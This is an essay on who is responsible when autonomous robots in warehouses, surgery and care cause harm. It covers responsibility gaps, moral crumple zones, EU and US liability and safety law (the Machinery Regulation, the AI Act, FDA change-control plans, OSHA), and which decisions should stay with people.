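When she refuses the tablet, impaired capacity is a reason to alert a carer sooner. People who can examine her should decide whether to try again later, change the medicine or give it despite her refusal, and her distress still counts against forcing it on her. At the stairs, there is a good argument for letting the robot block her way briefly while it calls for help, if somebody responsible for her care has approved this in advance. It should not hold her, because a machine strong enough to restrain an adult can easily injure a frail one. If nobody can come within a few minutes, the robot is confining her, and a handrail, a bedroom downstairs or more hours of human care would be better.

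## Who is responsible when an autonomous robot causes harm

When a surgical robot injures a patient, or a care robot traps someone in a fire, people will want to know who is to blame. Some philosophers worry that sometimes nobody will be, while others worry that the blame will fall on whoever stood closest to the machine. The injured person also needs somebody to pay for her treatment, and the law can often arrange this without deciding who deserves blame.

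### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines. The maker's instructions describe what the machine will do, and a user who follows them accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down a house, people blame whoever lit it, but if the candle explodes, they blame the maker.

Learning machines upset this arrangement because nobody can write down in advance everything they will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

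1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine causes harm, sometimes neither its maker nor its user had enough control or foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot bear blame.
4. Therefore, nobody is fairly to blame for some of these harms.

Matthias thought society could not realistically give up autonomous machines and would have to change its moral practices and laws. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that armies should not use them. Danaher explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Sparrow relied on just war principles, which Sparrow believed require someone to be responsible. Medicine has no equally strict rule. Patients who consent to surgery already accept some risk of an injury that is nobody's fault.

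### Testing the premises

The first premise depends on what a person must control and foresee to be responsible. Matthias requires the person to know the particular facts and to be able to choose between alternatives. If knowing the facts means predicting the particular accident, hardly anyone would be to blame for carelessness. A manager who leaves the gate of a robot cell unlocked doesn't know who will walk in or when, but she knows that someone might, and she could have locked it.

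Matthias considers statistical knowledge but rejects it because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. That is true, but people can be careless without being certain that harm will follow. A maker who knows from tests that an arm drops one heavy box in 1,000 can decide whether to let people stand underneath.

If control over the risk is enough, the second premise fails in some of Matthias's own examples. The lift's maker could have added a fixed rule that sends a car to any floor where someone has waited five minutes, even if the learned program would send it elsewhere. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. The dog's maker could have capped its speed.

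The premise is more plausible when a robot keeps learning in use, because the maker has not tested the later versions. Suppose a robot arm injures someone after a year of such learning, through a failure so rare that no affordable test would have revealed it. The maker had added sensible limits, and the employer had followed the instructions. There may well be nobody to blame. But such cases are a small part of what can go wrong with learned policies, and the maker still has to justify letting the arm's policy change in use.

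Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that nobody can "foresee and limit" what an autonomous robot does. However, he is using a "strict free-will-like version" of autonomy, and he says that nobody has yet built a robot capable of making its own decisions. Amazon's Robin arm, which works through a ranked list of picks, and Matthias's lift, which Champagne also cites, have nothing like free will. His objection therefore gives little reason to excuse the makers of present robots.

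A few philosophers reject the third premise. Danaher reports that Christian List compares some AI systems to group agents such as companies, which can bear a kind of responsibility. But a company has money to pay damages and managers who can change its conduct. Blaming a picking arm, which owns nothing, would not help an injured worker.

### Whether the remaining gap matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarizes the argument, there is no gap if people can trace responsibility to a human. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then the demand to blame someone was mistaken, so there is still no gap. Matthias himself accepts something similar about a remotely controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm. He holds that the technician on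 Earth is not responsible, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and that society bears the cost.

But an injury caused by a robot differs from one caused by a sandstorm, because a company chose to install the robot and profits from it. Even if the company did nothing wrong, an injured worker can reasonably expect an explanation, payment for her injury and an effort to prevent the next one. Danaher cites a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that treats these as different kinds of responsibility. Tigard's argument is convincing about blame, since it is unfair to blame someone who took all reasonable care, but it is less convincing about payment, because a person can owe money for a harm without having done anything wrong.

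Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but thinks they need not worry people much. In the passages Champagne quotes, he argues that makers, programmers and operators still have a reason to take care because they remain blameworthy if they are negligent, reckless or malicious. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. This shows that the term expresses disapproval, but not how much harm the gaps do. Königs's answer is more useful, although it works only if someone can find out who was careless.

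Danaher thinks people should welcome some responsibility gaps. He imagines a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever patient she saves, she fails the other, and she may carry the burden for years. If she asks a colleague to choose, the colleague carries it instead, whereas a machine would not suffer. Danaher limits his claim to tragic choices like this, so it has little bearing on a surgical error such as clipping the wrong duct, which fulfils no competing duty. Even in the doctor's case, somebody has to choose the machine's rule and may face the same dilemma while writing it. Danaher concedes that some designs make the burden heavier.

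Sven Nyholm offers a more practical way to find the responsible people. He compares robots to people who work under someone else's direction. A supervisor can be responsible for what her subordinate does without controlling each movement, and someone who supervises a robot can be responsible in the same way. Even if a robot is only a tool and cannot collaborate with anyone, its supervisor can still be responsible, because people also answer for how they use tools.

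It is hard to decide which person is in charge of an autonomous robot. In a warehouse, the maker updates the robot's policy, managers set the pace, and a worker stands beside the arm with a stop button. Anyone who asks only who was supervising may pick the worker, who is the supervisor in name but has the least control.

### The moral crumple zone

A worker who is blamed for harm caused by a robot she had little control over would be in a moral crumple zone. So would a driver who has to answer for a self-driving car on a road too dull to hold her attention. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that blaming the operator also protects the technology and the people behind it.

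Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in a tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter, and workers had tested valves under instructions that cut corners to save money.

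Elish's argument allows that the operators made mistakes. Their actions turned a minor accident into a major one, but they acted on misleading information. Blaming only them would have left the control room unchanged for the next crew.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at her phone, so she bears some blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car drive itself, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

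A moral crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap. If everyone believes the operator was at fault, nobody will investigate whether a designer could have prevented the harm.

### The forklift that did not brake

In an August 2026 article in Social Europe, European trade union officials imagined an incident involving a forklift that uses AI to detect imminent collisions and apply the brakes. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes and the system fails to recognise her, but the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Suppose instead that the driver brakes too late and she breaks a leg. Suppose also that the forklift's maker bought the detection model from a supplier, and that an integrator set the system up for this warehouse.

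A forklift driver may be unable to avoid hitting a person who appears in front of him. If the forklift is moving at 3 m/s when she appears 4 m ahead, and he needs one second to react, he travels 3 m before he brakes. At a deceleration of 3 m/s², he needs another 1.5 m to stop, so he hits her. An automatic braking system that reacted in 0.2 seconds would stop the forklift in 2.1 m. At 2 m/s, the driver could stop in about 2.7 m without that system. If he is attentive and keeps to the speed limit, the employer who set it has more control over the accident than he does.

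| | What they controlled | What they could know |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | His attention, and his speed within the limit | That people walk here, but not when detection will fail |
| Employer | The speed limit, the walkways, the stacks of boxes and the cleaning of sensors | Earlier near misses, if drivers feel free to report them |
| Integrator | The position and settings of the sensors | Blind spots at this site |
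| Maker | The choice of model, the braking rule, the warnings and the records | How the whole vehicle performs in tests |
| Model supplier | The training data and the tests of the model | Which people and postures the model tends to miss |

Several parties may share the blame. The supplier may have used few images of partly hidden people, the integrator may have skipped a test among the stacks, and the employer may have let the stacks grow too high. Each can also truthfully say that the accident would not have happened if one of the others had done better.

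A record of the last ten seconds before a robot hits someone could narrow down what failed considerably. If the camera images were too dark to show anyone, the lens may have been dirty. If the images clearly showed a person but the model detected nobody, investigators should examine the model. If the model detected the person but the brakes received no command, the fault lies in the braking software or its settings.

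*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing responsibility gaps into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The forklift case seems mainly epistemic, since somebody may well be to blame but nobody can find out who. This kind of gap is much easier to close than the one Matthias described, because a maker can add a recorder without knowing what the model will do. A maker who left the recorder out to save money can be to blame for that decision even if the cause of the accident stays unknown.

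### Paying without blaming

A worker injured by a robot may not have to wait for an investigation to receive compensation, because many countries require employers to carry insurance that pays for workplace injuries regardless of fault. In return, workers usually give up most of their right to sue their employer, but they can still sue the robot's maker. After a robot killed a worker at an American car plant in 1979, a jury awarded the worker's family $10 million from the company that made the robot system.

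Most countries have no insurance that compensates injured patients regardless of fault, so patients have to prove that someone was at fault or that a product was defective. Suppose surgeons injure the main bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder operations, and a future robot does so in only 1. Over 10,000 operations, the robot would injure 10 patients, about 20 fewer than surgeons would. A hospital that chose the robot for this reason did nothing wrong, and neither did a maker who tested it thoroughly. The 10 injured patients could therefore go uncompensated, while others benefit from the safer machine. The maker could pay each of them $500,000 by adding $500 to the price of every operation, which is a good reason to compensate them without requiring proof of fault.

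### Surgeon, hospital and manufacturer

Under current law, a surgeon is generally liable for malpractice if she falls below the standard of care and the patient suffers harm as a result, but a bad outcome alone does not make her liable. The standard of care is the skill and care of a reasonably competent surgeon in the same specialty. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) sets out this position in a white paper for SAGES, a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons.

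If the gallbladder robot suggests clipping the wrong duct and the surgeon agrees, the court has to decide whether a competent surgeon would have noticed the error. Her lawyer could point out that surgeons in the experiment with false overlays accepted most of the wrong suggestions because of automation bias or honest misjudgement. That defence might fail. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software, because physicians must verify critical information themselves. Rejecting the suggestion may not protect her either. In a survey, members of the public were no less likely to hold clinicians liable for a bad outcome if the clinicians had rejected an AI recommendation to depart from standard care.

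A hospital can be negligent if it buys a robot without checking it, uses it on patients it isn't approved for, skips updates or keeps using it after its results get worse. The manufacturer can be negligent if it tests the software poorly. It may also face product liability for a defective design or for failing to warn, for instance by not telling surgeons that the robot was never validated on inflamed gallbladders. Product liability is often called strict because the patient has to show that the product was defective, not that the maker was careless. But American courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible or a warning was adequate, so they still consider the maker's choices.

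Contracts can change who ends up paying. A manufacturer may require a hospital to cover the manufacturer's losses if a patient sues, and a small hospital may have to accept this to get the robot.

Hashimoto and colleagues describe how a bile duct injury can result from a combination of five failures, two by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. A court can divide liability among them. But surgeons generally accept that they are the "captain of the ship", with ultimate responsibility for the patient. This is admirable when a surgeon controls every instrument, but when software moves the instruments, it could lead her to accept blame for failures she didn't control. Leivaditis and colleagues warn against making surgeons solely responsible for failures of design, deployment or regulation.

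Precedents are scarce, and the best-known cases about surgical robots concern the teleoperated da Vinci. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, the robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation and the team had to finish without it. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the patient's claim against the manufacturer in 2009 because he had no expert evidence that the robot was defective or that a defect caused his injuries. Both could be even harder to prove when a learned policy controls the robot, since a robot that confuses two ducts may display no error.

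In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a patient suffered severe complications after the first da Vinci operation his surgeon performed without an experienced colleague to guide him. The jury sided with the manufacturer, but Washington State's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had failed to tell the jury that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The hospital needs those warnings because it decides which surgeons may use the robot.

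### Europe's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will make it easier to claim compensation for injuries caused by defective robots. EU countries have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Robots sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply both sets for years.

The directive counts software as a product, whether a company sells it separately or inside a machine. The supplier of the forklift's detection model can therefore be liable along with the forklift's maker. An integrator who substantially modifies a finished machine outside the original maker's control can also be liable as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

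A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court judging this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if the cause was software or updates within the maker's control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker of Matthias's lift could no longer defend itself simply by saying that the lift had changed its own settings. It might have to pay for an injury that it could not have predicted, even if it did not deserve blame.

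Such a maker may still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The directive lets member states restrict this defence under certain conditions, so patients harmed by the same robot could have different legal outcomes in different countries.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

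Disclosure does not help much in the forklift case, because the maker cannot hand over a record that does not exist. The second presumption is more promising. A witness saw the worker standing in front of the forklift, and the brakes did not engage. The maker would probably reply that no detector recognises everyone and that this one performed as well as others on the market. The court would then have to decide how often people are entitled to expect such a system to work.

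The directive does not cover claims against a surgeon for malpractice or against an employer for a badly planned warehouse. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025. National law will therefore still govern most of what surgeons, hospitals and employers owe.

Liability law also requires an injury. In the incident the union officials described, the driver stopped in time, so the worker has no damage to claim for and no court will order the manufacturer to disclose anything. The forklift could be back at work within minutes with the same fault.

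## What the law requires of human control

Liability law applies after a robot has hurt someone, while safety law applies when a company wants to sell a robot or put it to work. Safety law can require makers and employers to give people ways to supervise, correct or stop the machine. In Europe, the picking arm counts as machinery and the gallbladder robot as a medical device. In the United States, the maker of the gallbladder robot needs permission from the FDA, but no agency has to approve a picking arm before a warehouse installs it.

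### When a picking arm needs an outside assessment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Makers assess most machines themselves, but for six categories they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Two of the six concern AI and cover safety components and built-in systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

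Suppose two picking arms use a learned model to choose which package to lift. One has a laser scanner and a fixed program that stop it when somebody comes close. The other uses a neural network to detect people in camera images and slow the arm. Choosing a package is not a safety function, so the picking model needs no outside assessment in either arm. The network that detects people needs outside assessment if its behaviour counts as self-evolving, and the notified body then assesses only that system. A learned policy can therefore control every movement of an arm without an outside check, as long as something else protects people.

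This gives makers a reason to keep AI out of the safety functions, at least formally. DGUV Forum, a German magazine on workplace safety, points out that companies can use AI in assistance systems without a rigorous proof of safety. A maker could call its people detector an aid that warns workers, and use a scanner to stop the robot. That does no harm if the scanner works well on its own, but workers may come to rely on the warning.

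### Whether frozen models count as self-evolving

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and this condition is still unclear five years after the European Commission proposed the law. At the time of the proposal, *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (Mattiuzzo, Vock et al., 2021) called for a review of whether the law's conditions for AI were complete, clear and verifiable.

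Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that the term covers any system whose behaviour came from machine learning, even if the model no longer changes. On this view, the unpredictability comes from the learning, and a frozen network still responds to images in ways nobody programmed. Intertek would gain customers from this broad reading, but the Regulation gives it some support. One ground for putting a high-risk category on the strict list is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new technologies. This uncertainty also applies to frozen networks, since DGUV Forum reports that testing AI for machine protection requires new methods.

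The wording favours a narrower reading of "self-evolving". The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) describes, in its preamble, machines that can learn to perform new actions. It also tells makers to consider risks from an "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and a frozen model does not evolve after sale. If every learned model were self-evolving, the term would add nothing to the words "using machine learning approaches". A practical reason to treat frozen models more leniently is that a maker can test the exact version it sells.

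The dispute matters most for networks that a robot maker builds into its own machine. Detectors sold separately are on another list, and their makers may assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that these standards must cover all the relevant requirements. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body on occupational risks, no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Regulation. For now, a frozen detector sold separately therefore seems to need outside assessment on either reading.

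The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a seller of compliance software, reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat belts, vibrations and power lines. The editors had not fully agreed on the drafts about AI safety functions and were still finishing their notes on autonomous mobile machines. Manufacturers may have to choose a reading before any official guidance appears, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question for good.

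### Supervising, recording and correcting

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets some safety requirements only for mobile machines with an autonomous mode, such as the robots that carry shelves to pickers. Where relevant, these machines must have a "supervisory function" that lets a supervisor receive information remotely and only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the robot's protective devices are working. It must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view and alert them to danger. The robot must be unable to operate when the function is off.

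The robot must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while it follows a supervisor's orders. It must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk requires it. The supervisor therefore cannot order it to ignore a person in its path. She also cannot use the supervisory function to steer it around a fallen box, so she may have to send a colleague.

Every machine, including a fixed arm, must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years. If its behaviour is self-evolving and it operates with varying autonomy, it must also record the data behind its software's safety decisions and keep them for one year. For the forklift that failed to brake, this record could show whether the software had detected the worker. But if the detection model is frozen, the maker's duty to keep the record depends on the unsettled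 meaning of "self-evolving". The record is also only for proving compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see it.

Self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and they must be correctable "at all times" so that they remain safe. The Regulation does not specify who should make the correction or how quickly. It forbids changes to safety functions' limits if those changes could create a hazard, including changes the machine generates while it learns. A robot arm may therefore learn to grip better on site, but not to approach people faster.

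To reduce fatigue and stress, makers must take into account the principles of "avoiding a machine-determined work rate" and avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Both principles were already in the 2006 directive, yet warehouses still built stations where arriving shelves set the picker's pace. One reason is that the duty applies to how the maker designs the machine, while the employer decides how many robots to run and what rate to expect. A maker could include a control that lets the picker delay the next shelf, but the employer could still discipline her for using it.

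### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It imposes detailed duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in certain products. Those products originally included machinery, so the maker of a robot arm that uses machine learning to detect people could have had duties under both laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few provisions of the AI Act apply.

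In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

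The change for machinery was a short-notice amendment that long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. The European Parliament adopted the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

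Machine makers had pressed for relief from overlapping rules. In plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen of the VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, blames the AI Act for uncertainty and warns of "burdensome double regulation". The complaint is partly justified, because about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and each has to work out which law governs which part of its machine. But the AI Act already allowed makers to fit its checks into their existing risk and quality management, so Rauen probably overstates the duplication.

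Unions are concerned about the interim. Suppose a warehouse buys a forklift with AI-controlled brakes in March 2027. The Machinery Regulation's safety requirements apply in full, as EUROGIP emphasises. But if the forklift's built-in detection model is frozen and the narrow reading is correct, the maker may be able to sell the forklift without an outside assessment or a record of its decisions. The forklift could then stay in use for ten years, because new design requirements normally apply only to machines sold after they take effect.

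The move out of the AI Act did not create this gap by itself, because the AI Act's duties for products now also start on 2 August 2028, after the same amendment postponed them from August 2027. But the move adds a risk for workers, because the AI Act's duties will not apply instead if the Commission finishes its rules late or weakens them. The dispute over frozen models may also limit who has the new duties, since AI in a product is generally high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment.

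Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and requires employers to inform workers before using such a system. It is not among the requirements that the Commission must carry over. Other EU law still obliges employers to train workers and consult them about new technology, but the specific duty to give the supervisor authority no longer covers AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine.

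Software that evaluates workers' performance, or assigns tasks according to their behaviour, remains high-risk in its own right under the AI Act. The legal duties for such software start on 2 December 2027. A warehouse that uses AI to judge pickers' speed may therefore need human oversight of those judgements eight months before similar rules apply to its robots.

### Why the surgical robot stayed under both laws

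The gallbladder robot has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device regulation of 2017. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the AI Act applies alongside product laws in general because it addresses risks particular to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and is supposed to complement those laws without duplicating them. Machinery became an exception because of the sector's "specific nature", and probably also because the Machinery Regulation already had rules on self-evolving systems. The medical device regulation covers software but has no rules specific to AI.

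A surgical robot of this kind would almost certainly need assessment by a notified body under medical device law anyway, and the same assessment would cover the AI Act's requirements, so it would not need two separate inspections. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where it can limit overlapping duties, provided the product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, a revision of medical device law that would move medical devices to the same list as machinery. The July 2026 amendment did not include this change. Unless Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, the AI Act's requirements on human oversight will apply directly to surgical robots from 2 August 2028.

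### Human oversight under Article 14

Those requirements are in Article 14. Its first paragraph requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under the third, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker can build the measures into the robot, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

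The fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the gallbladder robot.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the operating theatre |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | The surgeon knows that the training data included few inflamed gallbladders, and can see which structure the robot has identified as the duct |
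| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The maker warns her that surgeons often accept wrong suggestions |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a confidence of 90% means, and when it is unreliable |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject a clip position or do the whole operation herself |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | When she stops the robot, it keeps its grip on a bleeding artery |

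The fifth paragraph requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, so it does not concern surgery.

Point (b) is probably the weakest, because physicians trained in AI still followed a model's wrong advice in the trial Sánchez reviewed. Point (d) is stronger, but a surgeon can't reverse a cut the way she can reverse a suggestion, so her right to override the robot is useful only if she can do so before it cuts. Point (e) is hard for a surgical robot to meet because the safe state changes during the operation.

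A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new duties start on 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Someone will have to decide whether retraining a robot's control policy counts as a significant change.

### How the FDA approves a robot and its later versions

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most surgical robots reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The da Vinci received this clearance in 2000. The De Novo route is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that they are safe and effective.

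A robot that decides where to clip a duct raises safety questions that a teleoperated robot does not. The FDA would therefore probably require the De Novo route or premarket approval. The maker would also need permission from the FDA and approval from an ethics board before a trial in patients.

The maker of a device that uses a learned policy will want to improve the policy after approval. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan and keeps the device within its intended use.

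Suppose the plan for the gallbladder robot lets the maker retrain the duct-recognition model on more images of inflamed gallbladders. The instruments, the force limits and the robot's task stay the same. Before release, the new version must identify the ducts in recordings of 3,000 operations not in its training data, without once mistaking the main bile duct for the duct to be cut. If it passes, the maker can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it makes one mistake, that upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000 and the maker is not allowed to install it.

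A good plan would set a minimum number of difficult cases and limit the number of attempts. If 300 of the recordings show inflamed gallbladders, a perfect result rules out only error rates above about 1% in the patients the update was meant to help. A version with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing, so if the maker tried ten such versions, each on new recordings, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

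If the maker also wanted the robot to free the gallbladder from the liver, it would have to apply again, because that is a new task. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

Approving updates in advance lets patients benefit sooner from a better model. But a plan that tests only the software would not show whether surgeons who learned to supervise the old version have become worse at catching errors.

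### American workplace law

US federal law regulates the warehouse that uses a picking arm much more than the arm's manufacturer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as the requirement to guard dangerous moving parts, and on the General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

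To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. Voluntary robot safety standards can help prove recognition. The clause can cover a new kind of robot, but it is hard to use against a hazard that nobody has documented. Penalties are also modest for a large company, with a maximum of $16,550 for a serious violation in 2025.

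The most specific protection is the lockout rule, which addresses the kind of accident behind many robot deaths. Before a worker repairs or services a machine that could start unexpectedly, she has to cut off its energy, attach her own lock to the switch and check that the machine is off. The rule exempts small, routine tasks during production, such as clearing some jams, if another measure protects her effectively. A switch at the robot arm that only she controls might qualify, but an ordinary software pause probably would not, since a colleague could cancel it.

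Federal law regulates the pace of work much less. Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics standard in 2001, so the agency has to use the General Duty Clause for repetitive strain injuries. Some states have passed laws on work quotas, but no federal rule for private warehouses corresponds to the European principle of avoiding a work rate set by a machine.

### Presence or evidence

A law can require a robot to have a human supervisor without requiring evidence that the supervisor could intervene in time. For mobile robots, the Machinery Regulation does not require constant attention, since it defines the supervisory function as "non permanent surveillance". It sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor and no time limit for responding. A warehouse could give one person 200 robots to supervise, provided that each robot supplied the required information and alerts. This is defensible for collisions,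 because each robot has to protect people by itself, but harder to defend for dangers that the robot does not detect, because the supervisor may receive no alert.

Article 14 comes closer to requiring evidence of effective oversight. A surgeon who cannot stop a clip before it closes does not oversee the robot "effectively", and the maker's technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures. Article 26 will also require hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a pass mark, so one notified body might accept a stop button and a training course, while another might ask how many deliberately introduced errors surgeons caught in a simulation.

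The FDA's guidance on testing is more specific, though it is not binding. It recommends that makers watch at least 15 people from each user group perform the critical tasks in simulated use. For the gallbladder robot, those tasks could include stopping a misplaced clip. Even if all 15 surgeons succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 18%. The tests are mainly for finding design flaws, and surgeons who know they are being tested may be more alert than in their hundredth routine operation.

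The General Duty Clause requires a supervisor only if OSHA can show that the lack of one is a recognised hazard. The lockout rule is much stricter. The worker has to check every time that the power is off, and the employer has to inspect the procedure at least once a year. The worker can check every time because the arm is at rest and the check takes a few seconds. A surgeon cannot safely test on her patient whether she would stop a wrong cut in time, so the evidence has to come from simulations before the operation.

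## Which decisions should stay with people

The law can require that a surgeon be able to stop a robot, but it does not settle which decisions she should make herself. Some writers would give each decision to whichever of the person or machine makes it better, while others would reserve certain decisions for people no matter how well a machine could make them. Supporters of meaningful human control want a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and someone who understands it to be accountable for what it does. Another approach lets authority shift between the person and the robot during the task, or lets people contest decisions they do not make.

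These answers are easiest to compare when applied to specific decisions, such as how many items a warehouse picker should handle per hour, when a robot arm should slow down near a person, where to clip a duct during surgery, and whether to depart from the surgical plan when bleeding starts.

### Letting the better performer decide

A patient having her gallbladder removed wants the correct duct clipped. If a robot clipped the wrong one less often than surgeons do, a hospital that insisted on the surgeon's judgement would injure more patients, and it would need to give them a very good reason for doing so.

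Having a surgeon check the robot may not give the hospital the best of both. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites evidence that people working with AI perform worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The pairs did better than people alone, but they fell furthest short of the better partner in tasks that involved making decisions.

Deciding what counts as better is harder. Software might predict more accurately than any manager how many parcels will leave a warehouse, and how many workers' wrists will hurt, at 250 picks an hour. Someone would still have to judge how many sore wrists an extra thousand parcels are worth. The aim is clearer in surgery, but an average can still mislead, because a robot might injure fewer patients overall but more of those with inflamed gallbladders. A hospital could then follow the principle by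 using the robot only for ordinary cases, but it would need separate test results for each kind of patient.

### Reserving decisions for people

The need for consent shows that who should make a decision does not depend only on who would make it best. A doctor may not operate without his patient's agreement, even if he could predict better than she could whether she would be glad of the operation afterwards. The decision concerns her body, so he owes it to her to let her make it. An older woman who refuses a pill from her care robot has a similar claim to decide for herself.

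People also have a good claim to decisions that depend on values. In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu and colleagues leave clinicians in charge of values, priorities and exceptions while robots carry out limited parts of the work. A surgeon may have to choose between a longer operation and a greater risk of leaving a gallstone behind. Patients would disagree about which is worse, and no test on pig gallbladders could show that a robot had chosen correctly.

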